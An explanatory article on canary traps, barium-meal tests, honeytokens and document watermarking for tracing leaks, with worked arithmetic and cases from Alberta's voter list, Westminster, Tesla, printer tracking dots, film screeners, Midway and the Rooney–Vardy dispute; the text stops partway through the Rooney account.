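# Canary traps, barium-meal tests and honeytokens for tracing leaks

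## How a marked copy can identify the source of a leak

To set a canary trap, the owner of a document gives each recipient a slightly different version, records who got which, and waits to see which version leaks. Spies, film studios, election offices and computer-security teams use related techniques, which vary widely but all depend on a marker, a unique element placed in material so that a leaked copy can be recognised later. The private record of which marker went to which recipient is called the register.

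There are several kinds of marker. In a canary trap, the owner varies the wording or layout from copy to copy. In a barium-meal test, the owner gives a false or traceable piece of information to only one suspect and watches whether it surfaces. A seeded record is an invented entry in a real list or database, such as a customer who does not exist. A honeytoken is planted data with no legitimate use, such as the password to an account that nobody needs, so any use of it signals a breach. A canary token is a honeytoken that sends an alert when somebody opens, fetches or uses it. A watermark is a hidden pattern in text, images or layout that the holder of a key can detect. In AI-generated text, the pattern can be purely statistical, a slight excess of certain word choices that a reader would not notice.

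Technical writers call a marker that is specific to one recipient a "fingerprint". *Advances in Security in Computing and Communications* (2017) calls a hidden identifier an ordinary watermark if it asserts ownership of a database, and a fingerprint if it differs from copy to copy so that the owner can trace an illegal redistribution.

### Where the names come from

The two espionage names both appear in books of 1987, one a memoir and the other a thriller.

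"Barium meal" was first a medical term. The patient drinks a liquid containing barium, which coats the inside of the oesophagus and stomach and makes them visible on an X-ray, as the National Cancer Institute's *barium-meal photofluorography* explains. Wiktionary's *barium meal* also lists the intelligence sense, which is to deliberately release traceable information to a suspect to see whether the suspect leaks it. Peter Wright, a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, reported the term in his memoir *Spycatcher*. The British government fought the book in the Australian courts, but the case does little to help verify Wright's account of the service's methods. A September 1986 minute in The National Archives' *The Spycatcher affair* explains that the government had declined to answer questions about the book's allegations because its claim rested on Wright's duty of confidentiality,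 regardless of whether the allegations were true.

The term "canary trap" comes from Tom Clancy's novel *Patriot Games*, in which the hero describes giving each numbered copy of a secret report its own mixture of paragraphs. Ben Zimmer, a language columnist, told the Concord Monitor, a New Hampshire newspaper, that Clancy appears to have coined the phrase or at least popularised it. Nobody seems sure why the phrase refers to a canary, but the best guess the newspaper could find was "singing like a canary", slang for a criminal talking to the police. The practice is older than the novel. The producer Harve Bennett had already marked individual copies of the script for the third *Star Trek* film, which came out in 1984.

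Some writers now use "canary trap" more loosely. Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better 'Canary Trap'* (2021) applies the term to finding leaks and also to hiding a true document among many false versions. Its wartime example is the British operation that planted false papers on a corpse to draw German attention from Sicily to Greece, which was a deception and involved no leaker. Dartmouth's researchers built a system that writes fakes plausible enough to fool a thief but too inaccurate to be useful. Someone tracing a leak needs copies that are accurate enough to use, because most recipients are honest and have to work from them.

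### Four steps that every method shares

The owner assigns a marker to each recipient, distributes the marked material, watches the places where a leak might surface, and checks any marker found there against the register. A case in Alberta, Canada, in the spring of 2026 involved all four steps.

Alberta's law allows political parties, members of the legislature and a few other recipients to hold a copy of the provincial list of electors, which contains the names and addresses of nearly three million people. Elections Alberta, the agency that runs provincial elections, adds fake names to every copy before handing it over, its lawyer, Joey Redman, explained in court. By late April, a separatist group called the Centurion Project had put a searchable database of voters online. Global News reported that investigators found fake names in the database and matched them to the copy the agency had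 given in 2025 to the Republican Party of Alberta, a pro-independence party. The agency confirmed in its statement *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) that security features in each list let it identify who had received which copy.

Watching for a leaked copy is open-ended because the owner seldom knows where it will appear. After the breach, Elections Alberta announced in its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* that staff who verify citizens' petitions would also check the signature sheets for the names seeded in the Republican Party's list. Because these voters do not exist, a signature in one of their names would strongly suggest that somebody had copied names from the list.

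Software can do much of the work of assigning markers and looking them up. *NCorr-FP* (2025), a scheme for marking tables of data, computes each recipient's marker, a string of bits, from a secret key and the recipient's identity number. To trace a leak, a second program extracts a candidate string from the suspect copy without needing the unmarked original. The scheme gives every recipient a score and flags those whose score passes a threshold as suspects. The result is a statistical judgement, whereas the Alberta investigators could simply compare names.

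### Detection, attribution and the person who held the copy

Detection means establishing that something has leaked, and attribution means establishing which copy it leaked from. An owner can sometimes do the first without the second. If a company plants the same fake customer in every copy of its mailing list, and that customer starts to receive advertising from a stranger, the company knows that the list has leaked but not which copy was the source. In Alberta, an anonymous tip led the agency to the leak, and the fake names then identified the copy. A canary token can both detect and attribute a leak if the owner places a different token in each copy.

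A match also identifies only the copy that leaked, not how it leaked. Redman told the court that he did not know whether a representative of the party had handed the list over or somebody had picked it up off a desk. The party denied any wrongdoing, and the Centurion Project attributed its data to an unnamed third party, according to Global News' *Scope of how many people accessed leaked voter list may be incomplete* (2026). None of this conflicts with the match. The fake names connect the online database to the 2025 copy, but ordinary investigation has to establish what happened in between, which is presumably why the judge ordered both organisations to identify everyone to whom they had given the list or access to it.

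Later copies also carry the markers. Elections Alberta counted 21 people who had full copies of the list through the Centurion Project. If one of those copies surfaced elsewhere with its fake names intact, the register would again lead to the Republican Party, even if nobody in the party was involved in the new leak.

An owner can trace a leak more closely to a person by giving each individual a separate copy instead of one per organisation. This requires many more markers, so the owner has to work out how many distinct copies the document can support.

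### How many differences a set of copies needs

The smallest possible marker is a single two-way difference. One sentence of a memo might have "began" in some copies and "started" in others, which sorts the recipients into two groups. A second difference, say "about" or "roughly", splits each group again and makes four patterns: began/about, began/roughly, started/about and started/roughly. Each further difference doubles the number of patterns, so *k* differences yield 2<sup>*k*</sup> patterns. Giving each of *N* recipients a different pattern therefore takes at least log<sub>2</sub> *N* two-way differences, rounded up to a whole number.

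Distinguishing 96 copies, the number in Clancy's novel, takes seven differences. Six give only 64 patterns (2<sup>6</sup>), so 32 copies would have to repeat a pattern already used, while seven give 128 (2<sup>7</sup>). A thousand recipients need only ten differences, and a million need only twenty.

A difference can also have more than two values. A place in the text with *m* alternatives can distinguish as many copies as log<sub>2</sub> *m* yes-or-no differences, so a date with ten possible values is enough to tell ten recipients apart. So many invented names are possible that a single seeded record, if it survives, can distinguish one copy among thousands.

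Seven differences are enough to distinguish 96 copies only if the owner can recover all seven from the leak. Press reports usually reveal fewer, because reporters quote a few sentences and paraphrase the rest. Suppose the owner has put one difference in each of seven paragraphs and the quotation covers three of them. Those three differences sort the copies into eight groups, leaving about twelve suspects. One remedy is to put a complete set of seven differences into every passage that somebody might quote on its own. A report with ten such passages then needs seventy differences.

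Another remedy is to place many variants throughout the text and choose them at random, independently for each copy. A fragment that shows *k* differences will then match any given innocent recipient's copy with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. With 96 copies, 95 of them innocent, an average of 95/2<sup>*k*</sup> innocent copies will match by accident. At seven differences that average is 0.74, and the chance that at least one innocent copy fits the fragment as well as the leaker's does is slightly more than half. At fourteen the average falls to about 0.006, or one accidental match in about 170 such leaks. Random assignment therefore roughly doubles the number of differences a fragment must contain, but it lets the owner use a fragment from anywhere in the document.

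### What makes a method good or bad

A method's usefulness in a given case depends on its capacity, how well its markers survive editing, how well they stay concealed, and how much it harms honest recipients. Capacity is the number of recipients the markers can distinguish, calculated as above.

The marks need to survive changes to the text, because leaked material rarely stays as it was. People retype it, shorten it, convert it to another format or tamper with it on purpose. If 96 copies use 96 of the 128 patterns that seven differences allow, many of those patterns differ in only one place, and a sub-editor who replaces one word can turn the leaker's pattern into that of an innocent recipient. The owner can detect such a change by adding an eighth difference, set so that every copy contains an even number of "yes" values. One altered word then makes the number odd, which it is in none of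 the original copies. Identifying the right copy despite the altered word takes eleven differences, with the patterns chosen so that any two differ in at least three places.

Recipients who collude are a harder problem than careless editors, because they can compare or mix their copies to expose or scramble the markers. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the example of film reviewers who each receive a marked advance copy and splice together scenes from several of them. Special codes can still identify one member of such a group, provided the group does not exceed a chosen size. In general, the owner cannot expect to identify more than one, because the group can always release one member's copy unchanged.

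An owner can keep secret which items are markers even after people learn that markers exist. After Redman's explanation in open court, any party in Alberta could learn that its list contains fake names, but it would still have to find out which of nearly three million names are fake. A honeytoken is more exposed, because an intruder who recognises it can leave it alone. If the marker is varied wording, a recipient who merely suspects one can paraphrase the whole document without finding the altered words.

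Marking can harm honest recipients in two ways. A marker can mislead people who rely on the material, as a false date in a schedule would, so one aim of *NCorr-FP* is to keep marked data useful and statistically similar to the original. The more serious harm is a wrong accusation. The false-accusation rate is the probability that the method names a recipient whose copy was not the source. If the look-up relies on a score, the owner can lower this rate by raising the threshold for an accusation, but will then miss more real leakers.

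An owner cannot improve all four properties at once. Adding more differences between copies raises capacity and helps a marker survive cuts and edits, but it also gives suspicious recipients more to notice and leaves honest ones working from a more heavily altered text. The number of acceptable changes depends on the material. A chatty staff memo can absorb dozens of changed words without harming anyone, while changing a single word in a contract may alter what somebody owes.

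## Copies that differ in wording, layout or print

Jack Ryan, the hero of *Patriot Games*, makes 96 different copies by mixing six versions of each summary paragraph. He makes the paragraphs lurid to tempt a reporter into quoting them word for word, and claims that a quotation from two or three of them is enough to identify the copy. He says there are over a thousand possible mixtures, which would fit a summary of four paragraphs (6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296) but not three (6<sup>3</sup> = 216).

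### Identifying a copy from part of the text

Ryan's claim is too strong, because quotations from two paragraphs may not identify a single copy. Each paragraph has six versions, so a quotation from one narrows the 96 copies to about sixteen. Quotations from two paragraphs narrow them to 2.7 on average, since there are only 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of versions. No assignment of versions can give each of the 96 copies its own pair.

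Three paragraphs have 216 combinations, enough to give each of the 96 copies a different one if Ryan chooses the mixtures carefully. Any three paragraphs that a reporter quotes occur together in six mixtures, which differ only in the paragraph the reporter left out. One of the six is the leaker's. If Ryan picked his 96 mixtures at random from the 1,296, there is about a 32 per cent chance that at least one of the other five went to somebody else, leaving him with more than one suspect.

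He can remove that risk by using paragraph 4 as a check on the others. He numbers the six versions of each paragraph from 0 to 5 and chooses freely for paragraphs 1, 2 and 3, which allows 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 different copies. For paragraph 4 he adds the three numbers, divides by 6 and uses the remainder, an operation that mathematicians call addition modulo 6. If the versions are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the rule is

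*d* = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 6.

If a copy's first three paragraphs are versions 4, 3 and 5, they add up to 12, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 6, so paragraph 4 is version 0. If a reporter quotes only paragraphs 1, 2 and 4, Ryan sees versions 4, 3 and 0. Paragraph 3 must then be version 5, the only one that brings 4 + 3 = 7 up to a multiple of 6. The same reasoning works whichever paragraph is missing, so any three paragraphs are enough to identify the copy. The repair requires no extra writing, but it lowers the number of distinct copies from 1,296 to 216, which is still more than twice what Ryan needs.

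If all four paragraphs leak, paragraph 4 also serves as a check, like the extra eighth difference described earlier. If its number does not match the sum, somebody has altered a paragraph or combined paragraphs from different copies.

For any two paragraphs to identify a copy, Ryan would need at least ten versions of each, because nine give only 81 pairs. With eleven, he could choose version numbers *a* and *b* freely for paragraphs 1 and 2, then use *a* + *b* for paragraph 3 and *a* + 2*b* for paragraph 4, taking remainders after division by 11. Any two of the four numbers determine *a* and *b*, and this gives 121 possible copies. But Ryan would have to write 44 paragraphs instead of 24.

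This assumes that Ryan can recognise a version from whatever the reporter quotes, which may be one sentence. Telling six versions apart takes three places where the wording has two alternatives, so ideally every sentence worth quoting would contain at least three. Ryan uses a thesaurus program to shuffle synonyms, but few synonyms are exact. In an intelligence report, a reader may well take "likely" and "probable" to mean the same thing and "possible" to mean something weaker, so somebody has to check each version before it goes out.

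### Varied wording in Westminster and at Tesla

In December 2020, Mark Spencer was chief whip of Britain's governing Conservative Party, the MP in charge of its discipline. He wrote to ministerial aides to warn them against leaking. Three days later, the political gossip website Guido Fawkes published an image of the letter. Downing Street then sacked Andrew Lewer, an MP who was an aide at the Home Office.

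Strathspey Herald's *Ministerial aide sacked after leaking of letter warning against leaking*, an agency report, cited several Whitehall sources who confirmed that the sacking followed a "canary trap" investigation. Both that report and BBC News' *Andrew Lewer* said only that each recipient's letter was understood to have small differences in language. The columnist John Rentoul, in *Leak inquiries are so rarely successful*, stated this as fact and congratulated Spencer. He wrote that he knew plenty of civil-service legends about documents retyped with tiny changes but had never heard of anyone doing it successfully.

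The website made Spencer's task easier by publishing an image, which preserves every word. Rentoul, a journalist himself, therefore advised other journalists not to reproduce a whole document when the story matters.

BBC News reported that Lewer denied leaking and suggested that one of his staff might have been involved. As in Alberta, the match identified the leaked copy but not the person who leaked it. Spencer did not have to settle that question, because Lewer held an unpaid post at the prime minister's discretion. The government could remove him from it on suspicion alone, and he remained an MP.

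According to a 2009 report by the news site Gawker, cited by The Intercept (2022), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, sent each employee a slightly different version of an e-mail that he expected somebody to pass to the press. Some copies had "I am" where others had "I'm". The e-mail reportedly asked staff to sign a new non-disclosure agreement, and the trap failed when Tesla's general counsel, its chief lawyer, forwarded his own copy to the whole company, giving everyone the same version.

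That gave every employee a second version to compare with their own. If Musk had chosen at random between two wordings in each marked place, any two copies would differ in about half of those places, so a single comparison would reveal about half of them. Employees could also leak the second version without risk, because the register would lead to the lawyer. The general counsel presumably did not know about the trap and handled the matter as a company's lawyer might handle any routine legal request. An owner who hides a canary trap from senior colleagues risks such accidents.

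### Marks in the spacing

Elon Musk has said that Tesla identified a leaker by varying only the spacing in its e-mails. In 2008 the Silicon Valley blog Valleywag published a letter from a Tesla insider who revealed that the company had only about $9 million in cash. Four days later, an employee apologised for writing it. When asked on Twitter years afterwards how Tesla had found the leaker, Musk answered that the company had sent everyone apparently identical e-mails, each with its own pattern of one or two spaces between sentences.

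Other accounts differ from Musk's. The Intercept points out that in Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, Musk retyped the letter, printed it and searched the printer logs for a document of about the same size, while The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout left near a copier. Spacing in a company e-mail can also identify only someone who passes on that e-mail, and the employee wrote the letter that Valleywag published. Musk's method would have worked only if the same person had also leaked one of the marked e-mails, which his answer did not mention. His account is weak evidence that anyone has caught a leaker this way.

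Each sentence can carry one binary digit, with one space after it for 0 and two for 1. The Intercept calculates that nine sentences give 512 patterns, more than enough for a company that then had fewer than 400 employees. That figure counts a space after the last sentence. Musk described spaces between sentences, and nine sentences have only eight gaps, which give 256 patterns, so Tesla would have needed a tenth sentence. The pattern is also easy to lose, because web browsers normally show two ordinary spaces in a row as one. A blogger who pasted the e-mail into a web page could erase the pattern without knowing it was there.

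In the mid-1990s, Jack Brassil and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed line-shift coding, a more robust way to mark printed pages through spacing. Their software moves selected lines of text up or down by a tiny distance, such as 1/300 of an inch (less than a tenth of a millimetre), and leaves the neighbouring lines in place as a reference. To read the marker, the owner scans the page, straightens the image and measures the gaps above and below each movable line. A line that has moved up has a smaller gap above it than below.

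The method resists photocopying because it compares two gaps on the same page. A copier may enlarge or shrink the page slightly, but it changes both gaps in the same proportion, so the smaller gap stays smaller. The Bell Labs group reported that readers did not notice the shifts and that the software could still identify photocopied pages reliably. A page of 41 lines has 20 movable lines, each between two fixed lines, which gives 2<sup>20</sup> patterns, or about a million.

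Brassil and his colleagues also proposed moving words slightly left or right and altering the shapes of letters, for example by lengthening the upright stroke of a "b" or an "h". A page has many more words than lines, so moving words allows a longer marker. But text with a straight right-hand margin already has uneven gaps between words, so the owner needs the unmarked original to see which words have moved. Lines are normally evenly spaced, so the owner can detect a moved line without the original.

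The Intercept notes the irony that an early purpose of marking documents was to protect newspaper and magazine articles from unauthorised copying, while journalists now have to worry about marks in the documents their sources give them. A leaker or an editor can defeat any spacing mark by retyping the text.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

A computer stores each character as a number, and some characters with different numbers look the same on the screen, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a". An owner can mark each "a" in a document as 0 by using the Latin letter or as 1 by using the Cyrillic one. Unicode, the international standard for numbering characters, also includes some characters that have no width. If one invisible character stands for 0 and another for 1, a string of seven between two words is enough to distinguish Clancy's 96 copies, and the owner can repeat the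 string in every sentence.

Markers like these usually survive copying and pasting, which destroys line shifts. They barely affect honest recipients, although a search will occasionally miss a word because it contains a Cyrillic letter. But anyone who suspects them can easily find them with a short program that lists every unusual character in a file, and then replace them all.

Genius, a website where users transcribe and annotate song lyrics, suspected that Google was showing its lyrics in search results. It marked the lyrics in a way that was visible but that nobody was likely to notice, mixing straight and curly apostrophes so that, read as the dots and dashes of Morse code, they spelled "red-handed". The same pattern appeared on Google, according to The Intercept.

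The nine letters take 22 dots and dashes, so a song with 22 apostrophes can hold the whole message. If somebody chose between the two kinds of apostrophe at random, this exact sequence would come up once in about four million songs. In practice an accident is even less likely, because most people type the same kind throughout. The pattern is therefore very strong evidence that the text came from Genius, but it doesn't show who took it, because Genius put the same message in its lyrics for every visitor. Google replied that it licensed its lyrics from other companies, and the copying could have happened at one of those.

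Genius sued Google and LyricFind, one of its suppliers, in December 2019. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, which generally belongs to songwriters and their publishers, so it argued that the defendants had broken its website's terms of use. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in August 2020, ruling that federal copyright law overrides such a claim. The decision did not depend on whether Genius's apostrophes proved copying. An appeals court agreed in March 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023.

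### Dots that colour printers add

Many colour laser printers automatically mark every page they print. Xerox and Canon developed the technique in the mid-1980s, when Xerox wanted to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to forge banknotes. The printer adds a grid of yellow dots, each about a tenth of a millimetre across and barely visible on white paper. Their positions record the machine's serial number and the date and time of printing. The public learned of the dots in 2004, after Dutch authorities had used them to pursue counterfeiters.

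A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, collected sample pages and worked out the code in Xerox's DocuColor printers. The code uses a grid of fifteen columns and eight rows, with one column and one row serving as checks. The printer sets the check dots so that each column, and each row except the check row, has an odd number of dots. If an examiner misreads one dot of the message, one column and one row will have an even number of dots, and the mistake is where they cross. Printers also repeat the pattern, about 150 times on an A4 sheet in one typical layout, so a scrap of the page can be enough to read the code.

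The dots identify the printer and the minute of printing. To trace the page to a person, an investigator also needs a record of who was using the printer at that time, which an office with a log-in system may have and a copy shop probably does not. The document's owner does not have to mark the file in advance, because a recipient who prints it adds the dots. This is why some journalists suspected that such dots had helped investigators in the 2017 case of Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor.

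In 2018, researchers at the Technical University of Dresden examined 106 printer models from 18 manufacturers and found four coding schemes for the tracking dots that printers add to pages. They then released software that reads the dots and prints extra ones on top to make the code unreadable.

### Coded scripts and film tapes

Film studios were marking individual copies before spacing codes existed, although the evidence for the best-known example is weak. Before *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan* came out in 1982, fans learned that the popular character Spock would die in it. According to Mark Altman, a *Star Trek* historian quoted in CinemaBlend's *Star Trek II Spoilers*, every copy of the script had a code, and the leaked copy had Gene Roddenberry's. Roddenberry had created the series, but the studio had taken control of the film away from him.

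Altman was speaking decades later, and in the quoted remarks he does not describe the code or say who checked it. He also concluded more than a code can show. Some people blamed Roddenberry's secretary, Susan Sackett, and Altman accepted that she might have sent the script, but he insisted that the leaker was "unquestionably" Roddenberry. Uproxx's *How ‘Star Trek’ Creator Gene Roddenberry Got ‘Kicked Upstairs’*, which draws on a memoir by the actor William Shatner, describes Roddenberry's role only as alleged.

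SlashFilm's *The Star Trek Actor Who Spoiled Spock's Death Before Wrath Of Khan* cites a rival explanation from a Philadelphia newspaper, which reported on 31 August 1981 that cast member Walter Koenig had let the death slip. Both stories could be true. A spoken remark carries no code, so the script cannot show how the news first got out.

The evidence for the third film, whose marked scripts the Concord Monitor described, is not much firmer. RR Auction, which sold an early outline of the story, adds that the studio chemically treated even the final scripts so that it could trace copies to the originals, but does not explain the chemistry. The plot leaked anyway, and dealers at a fan convention sold what was supposedly the producer's outline for $5, according to Fanlore's *The Leaked Script for "The Search for Spock"*.

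The case of Carmine Caridi is much better established. Caridi was an actor and a member of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences. Studios send Academy members advance copies of films, known as screeners, to watch before voting on the Academy Awards. For the awards of early 2004, they marked each member's tapes with a unique code. When a pirated copy of *Something's Gotta Give* appeared online that January, investigators traced its code to Caridi. He admitted he had been sending his screeners to Russell Sprague, an acquaintance in Illinois, who copied them. Caridi said he had taken no money.

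The Academy expelled Caridi in February 2004. That November a federal court in California ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000 over two other films, *Mystic River* and *The Last Samurai*. This was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not contest the case, so nobody challenged the code's reliability before a judge. But Caridi's admission confirmed the code's result. It also revealed that somebody else had made the copies, which the code could not show.

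### Which markers survive copying

A leaker can pass on a document as a file, a photograph, retyped text or a summary, and each form destroys different markers. The table is based on how the markers work, not on a comparative test.

| Marker | Copying and pasting | Photograph of the page | Retyping | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied wording | Survives | Survives | Survives | Usually lost |
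| One or two spaces between sentences | Survives in some programs | Often survives | Usually lost | Lost |
| Shifted lines or words | Lost | Survives if the image is sharp enough | Lost | Lost |
| Straight and curly apostrophes | Usually survives | Survives if legible | Usually lost | Lost |
| Look-alike letters | Usually survives | Usually lost | Lost | Lost |
| Invisible characters | Usually survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
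| Printer dots | Not applicable | Needs a sharp colour image | Lost | Lost |

Carefully retyping a document removes markers in its layout and print but keeps those in its wording. The Intercept therefore advises journalists not to quote a document unless they can compare several copies. Paraphrasing removes the varied wording, but a changed fact can survive it. If one recipient's memo gives the date of a meeting as the 12th and everyone else's gives the 14th, a reporter who summarises the memo in new words may still print the 12th.

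An owner can combine markers. Spacing or invisible characters will identify a copy that somebody carelessly forwards or photographs, and a few changes of wording can still identify it if the leaker retypes the text. The combination also helps against a recipient who looks for markers, finds some odd characters and stops looking.

### Automated marking for every recipient

Writing the versions by hand is practical for a few dozen letters, but a company with thousands of employees needs software to create the copies, deliver each to the right person and record who received which. People are less wary of an e-mail sent to a group address, so a hypothetical system described by The Intercept makes each marked copy look like a message to the whole group. It removes everyone but one person from the group, sends that person a marked copy, and repeats this for each member.

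EchoMark, an American company, sells automated marking of this kind. The details here come from the company or from trade publications that repeat its claims. According to Pulse 2.0's *EchoMark*, the product connects to an organisation's e-mail system and adds a personal watermark to each recipient's e-mails and PDF files, with no extra software on the recipient's computer. After a leak, the customer uploads the leaked material and supposedly learns the source within five minutes. Customers can also choose visible marks, which warn recipients that their copies are traceable. SecurityInfoWatch's *EchoMark unveils image watermarking for advanced visual content security* makes the same claim for charts, product designs and satellite photographs.

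According to the Polish games site gram.pl, Batterberry described thousands of tiny adjustments to line spacing at the Game Developers Conference, which people cannot see but AI can detect. This part of the method is close to what Bell Labs did in the 1990s without modern AI. The figure of thousands must refer to long documents or include the gaps between words and letters, because an ordinary page has only about forty lines. AI may help with the harder job of measuring the spacing in a crooked phone photograph. The directory CyberSecTools repeats the company's claim that its watermarks survive printing, screenshots and phone cameras, which is plausible for line spacing if the picture is good.

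Help Net Security's *EchoMark's API detects, investigates, and identifies the source of data leaks* includes the claim that EchoMark is the only company to watermark plain text. Plain text has no line positions to adjust, so a marker in it must consist of characters, ordinary spaces or wording. None of these was a new idea. Musk's altered e-mails were plain text with marked wording, though he was not selling the method.

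There is little evidence that the product has caught leakers. EchoMark has announced that a customer used it to find the source of a leaked e-mail, the company's first such success, but withheld the customer's identity and other details. Outsiders cannot tell whether the person identified admitted to the leak, whether other evidence supported the finding, or how much of the e-mail had leaked. The customer's praise shows that it was satisfied with the finding, but does not show that the finding was correct.

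The claim of a five-minute answer covers only speed, and a buyer would also want to know how often the software misses a leak or names the wrong person. The risk of naming an innocent person rises with the number of recipients. If a damaged photograph has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any particular innocent recipient, the chance that it matches at least one is about 0.1 per cent with 96 recipients and nearly 10 per cent with 10,000. An independent tester could measure both error rates by photographing, cropping and retyping marked documents, mixing in some unmarked ones, and counting the missed leaks and the innocent people named.

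## Telling one suspect one false fact

The marker in a barium-meal test is a false fact that the suspect can pass on in conversation or by telephone, so the test needs no document. This makes it usable where a canary trap is not, since a canary trap works only on material that circulates in copies.

### How to run the test

The tester first chooses a false fact that will interest whoever receives the leaks, since otherwise the suspect will have no reason to pass it on. The fact must also be hard to guess. A rumour that a minister will resign on 4 May, during a visit to Hull, is much better than a rumour that he may resign, because newspapers often print the vaguer kind anyway.

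The tester then tells the false fact to the suspect and nobody else, not even colleagues, because a colleague who repeats it in good faith could get it to the press by another route. After that, the tester watches the place where earlier leaks appeared. In espionage, the tester can sometimes create the place to watch. For example, the tester might tell a suspected double agent that secret papers are waiting at a dead drop, a hiding place where spies leave things for each other, and then check it for signs of disturbance. A curious child could also disturb it, so the tester repeats the test with a new fact and a new place, since several disturbances in a row are unlikely to be coincidence.

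The suspect may be innocent, and may believe the false story and act on it. An aide who thinks the minister is about to resign might start looking for another job. The safest choice is a story that would excite an outsider but give the suspect no reason to change their own plans.

### What Peter Wright reported

In *Spycatcher*, Wright describes the barium meal as a standard practice that MI5 had used for many years. He was in a position to know, and the book discusses the service's techniques at length. According to the National Archives, the book was scandalous but contained little that was new or surprising.

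In *Spycatcher*, Wright alleged that MI5 and the CIA had conspired to overthrow a Labour prime minister, but he conceded on BBC television in 1988 that his account of the plot was unreliable. Tim Tate, who wrote a book about the *Spycatcher* affair, told the podcast SpyCast (2024) that detecting spies from fragments, some second-hand and some just gossip, is like a Rorschach test, in which people see different shapes in the same inkblot.

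That criticism applies more to Wright's choice of suspects than to his description of MI5's methods. His memoir is reasonable evidence that MI5 used barium meals and called them that, but weak evidence that any particular test identified the right person. A well-designed test leaves less room for imagination, because the tester decides beforehand which fact would count as a match.

### "AF is short of water"

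In May 1942 the US Navy used the same logic to find out what a code word meant. Its codebreakers at Pearl Harbor had seen Japanese messages about a coming operation against a place called "AF". Their leader, Joseph Rochefort, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, believed that AF was Midway, a small American atoll north-west of Hawaii. According to the US Department of Defense's *Battle Midway*, the codebreakers had seen other designators beginning with "A" but could still only make educated guesses about the next Japanese move. According to the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, others in naval intelligence suggested Samoa, Hawaii or even the American west coast. Nimitz had limited forces and could not commit them without better evidence.

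Rochefort and a veteran analyst, Jasper Holmes, worked out the solution in conversation. Midway would radio an uncoded report of trouble with its water supply, so that Japanese listening stations would understand it. The historian Frederick Parker, in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, attributes the decision to Nimitz's command and describes an urgent message to naval headquarters in Honolulu. The Americans then intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of water. The NSA dates the result to 22 May, when the navy's radio-intelligence unit in Melbourne circulated it.

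In a leak inquiry, the tester knows where the false fact started and wants to find out who passed it on. Nimitz knew the Japanese would pass on the false report of a water shortage, and wanted to learn their code name for the place it came from. Only Midway had reported a shortage, so when the Japanese reported that AF was short of water, AF was almost certainly Midway.

If no such report had appeared, he would have learned very little, because the Japanese might have missed the broadcast, thought it unimportant, suspected a trick, or reported it in a message that the Americans could not read.

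### Searching among many suspects

Testing suspects one at a time is slow. A tester with eight suspects can instead tell four of them the same false fact. If it surfaces, the leaker is one of those four; otherwise, the leaker is one of the other four. Splitting the remaining four in the same way leaves two, and a third round leaves one. *N* suspects need log<sub>2</sub> *N* rounds, rounded up, which is also the number of two-way differences a canary trap needs.

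This works if there is exactly one leaker and everything that person hears gets out. Suppose the leaker passes on only half of what they hear. In each round, the leaker has a one-in-two chance of being in the group that heard the story and, if so, a one-in-two chance of keeping quiet, so the tester discards the wrong half a quarter of the time. With eight suspects, the chance of getting all three rounds right is (3/4)<sup>3</sup>, or 42 per cent, so the search is more likely to end with an innocent person than with the leaker.

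In the worst case, none of the false facts surfaces in any round. The tester is left with the one suspect who was never told a false fact, and has no evidence against that person.

A more careful tester tells each half a different story and eliminates nobody until one of the stories surfaces. If the leaker passes on only half the stories they hear, each round takes two attempts on average, so eight suspects take about six attempts instead of three. If both stories surface, there may be a second leaker. But every remaining suspect hears something false at each attempt, and the groups may compare stories. Early in the search, an innocent person may also repeat a story to the leaker in the other group. Before accusing anyone, the tester should give the last suspect a new fact that nobody else has heard and wait for it to surface.

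### Why silence proves little

Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a suspect is the leaker, and let *q* be the chance that an item given to the leaker surfaces. If the suspect is innocent, assume that nothing will surface. After *n* items have failed to appear, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the suspect is the leaker as

*p*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (*p*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − *p*).

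Suppose a suspect has a 20 per cent prior probability of guilt and, if guilty, would leak any given item half the time. The chance that the suspect is guilty and does not leak the first item is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance that the suspect is innocent is 0.8. If the first item does not leak, the probability of guilt therefore falls to 0.1/0.9, or 11 per cent. After three items without a leak, it is 0.025/0.825, or 3 per cent.

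The figure of 3 per cent, which seems nearly to clear the suspect, depends heavily on the guess that half of all items would surface. A guilty suspect may pass on only the best stories, and a newspaper may print only some of those. If one item in fifty surfaces, three items that fail to surface lower the probability only from 20 per cent to 19, and about a hundred are needed to lower it to 3.

The formula also treats each item as an independent trial. But a suspect who senses a trap may leak nothing for months, and in that case three planted items that don't leak provide little more evidence of innocence than one.

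### Coleen Rooney's invented stories

All of these difficulties arose in a test that led to a well-known English libel trial. Coleen Rooney and Rebekah Vardy are television personalities whose husbands both played football for England. From 2017 The Sun, a tabloid newspaper, printed stories based on posts that Rooney had shared only with the 300 or so followers of her private Instagram account. In *Vardy v Rooney*, Mrs Justice Steyn (2022) reconstructed how Rooney responded.

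Rooney complained to her followers about the leaks and came to suspect Vardy, who seemed close to The Sun. In February 2019 she removed Vardy from the account, then let her back in to be certain. Instagram "stories" suited her purpose because they disappear after 24 hours, the poster can hide them from chosen followers, and a list shows which accounts have viewed them.

On 8 April, as her family left Washington for a holiday in Mexico, Rooney tried to post stories that only Vardy's account could see. Another follower saw each of her two trial posts, so she corrected the settings. She then posted a photograph of an aeroplane seat with a caption about finding out what "gender selection" involved. She had no such plan, but it was plausible because she had four sons and the press had speculated about whether she would ever have a daughter. The story's viewer list showed only Vardy's account.

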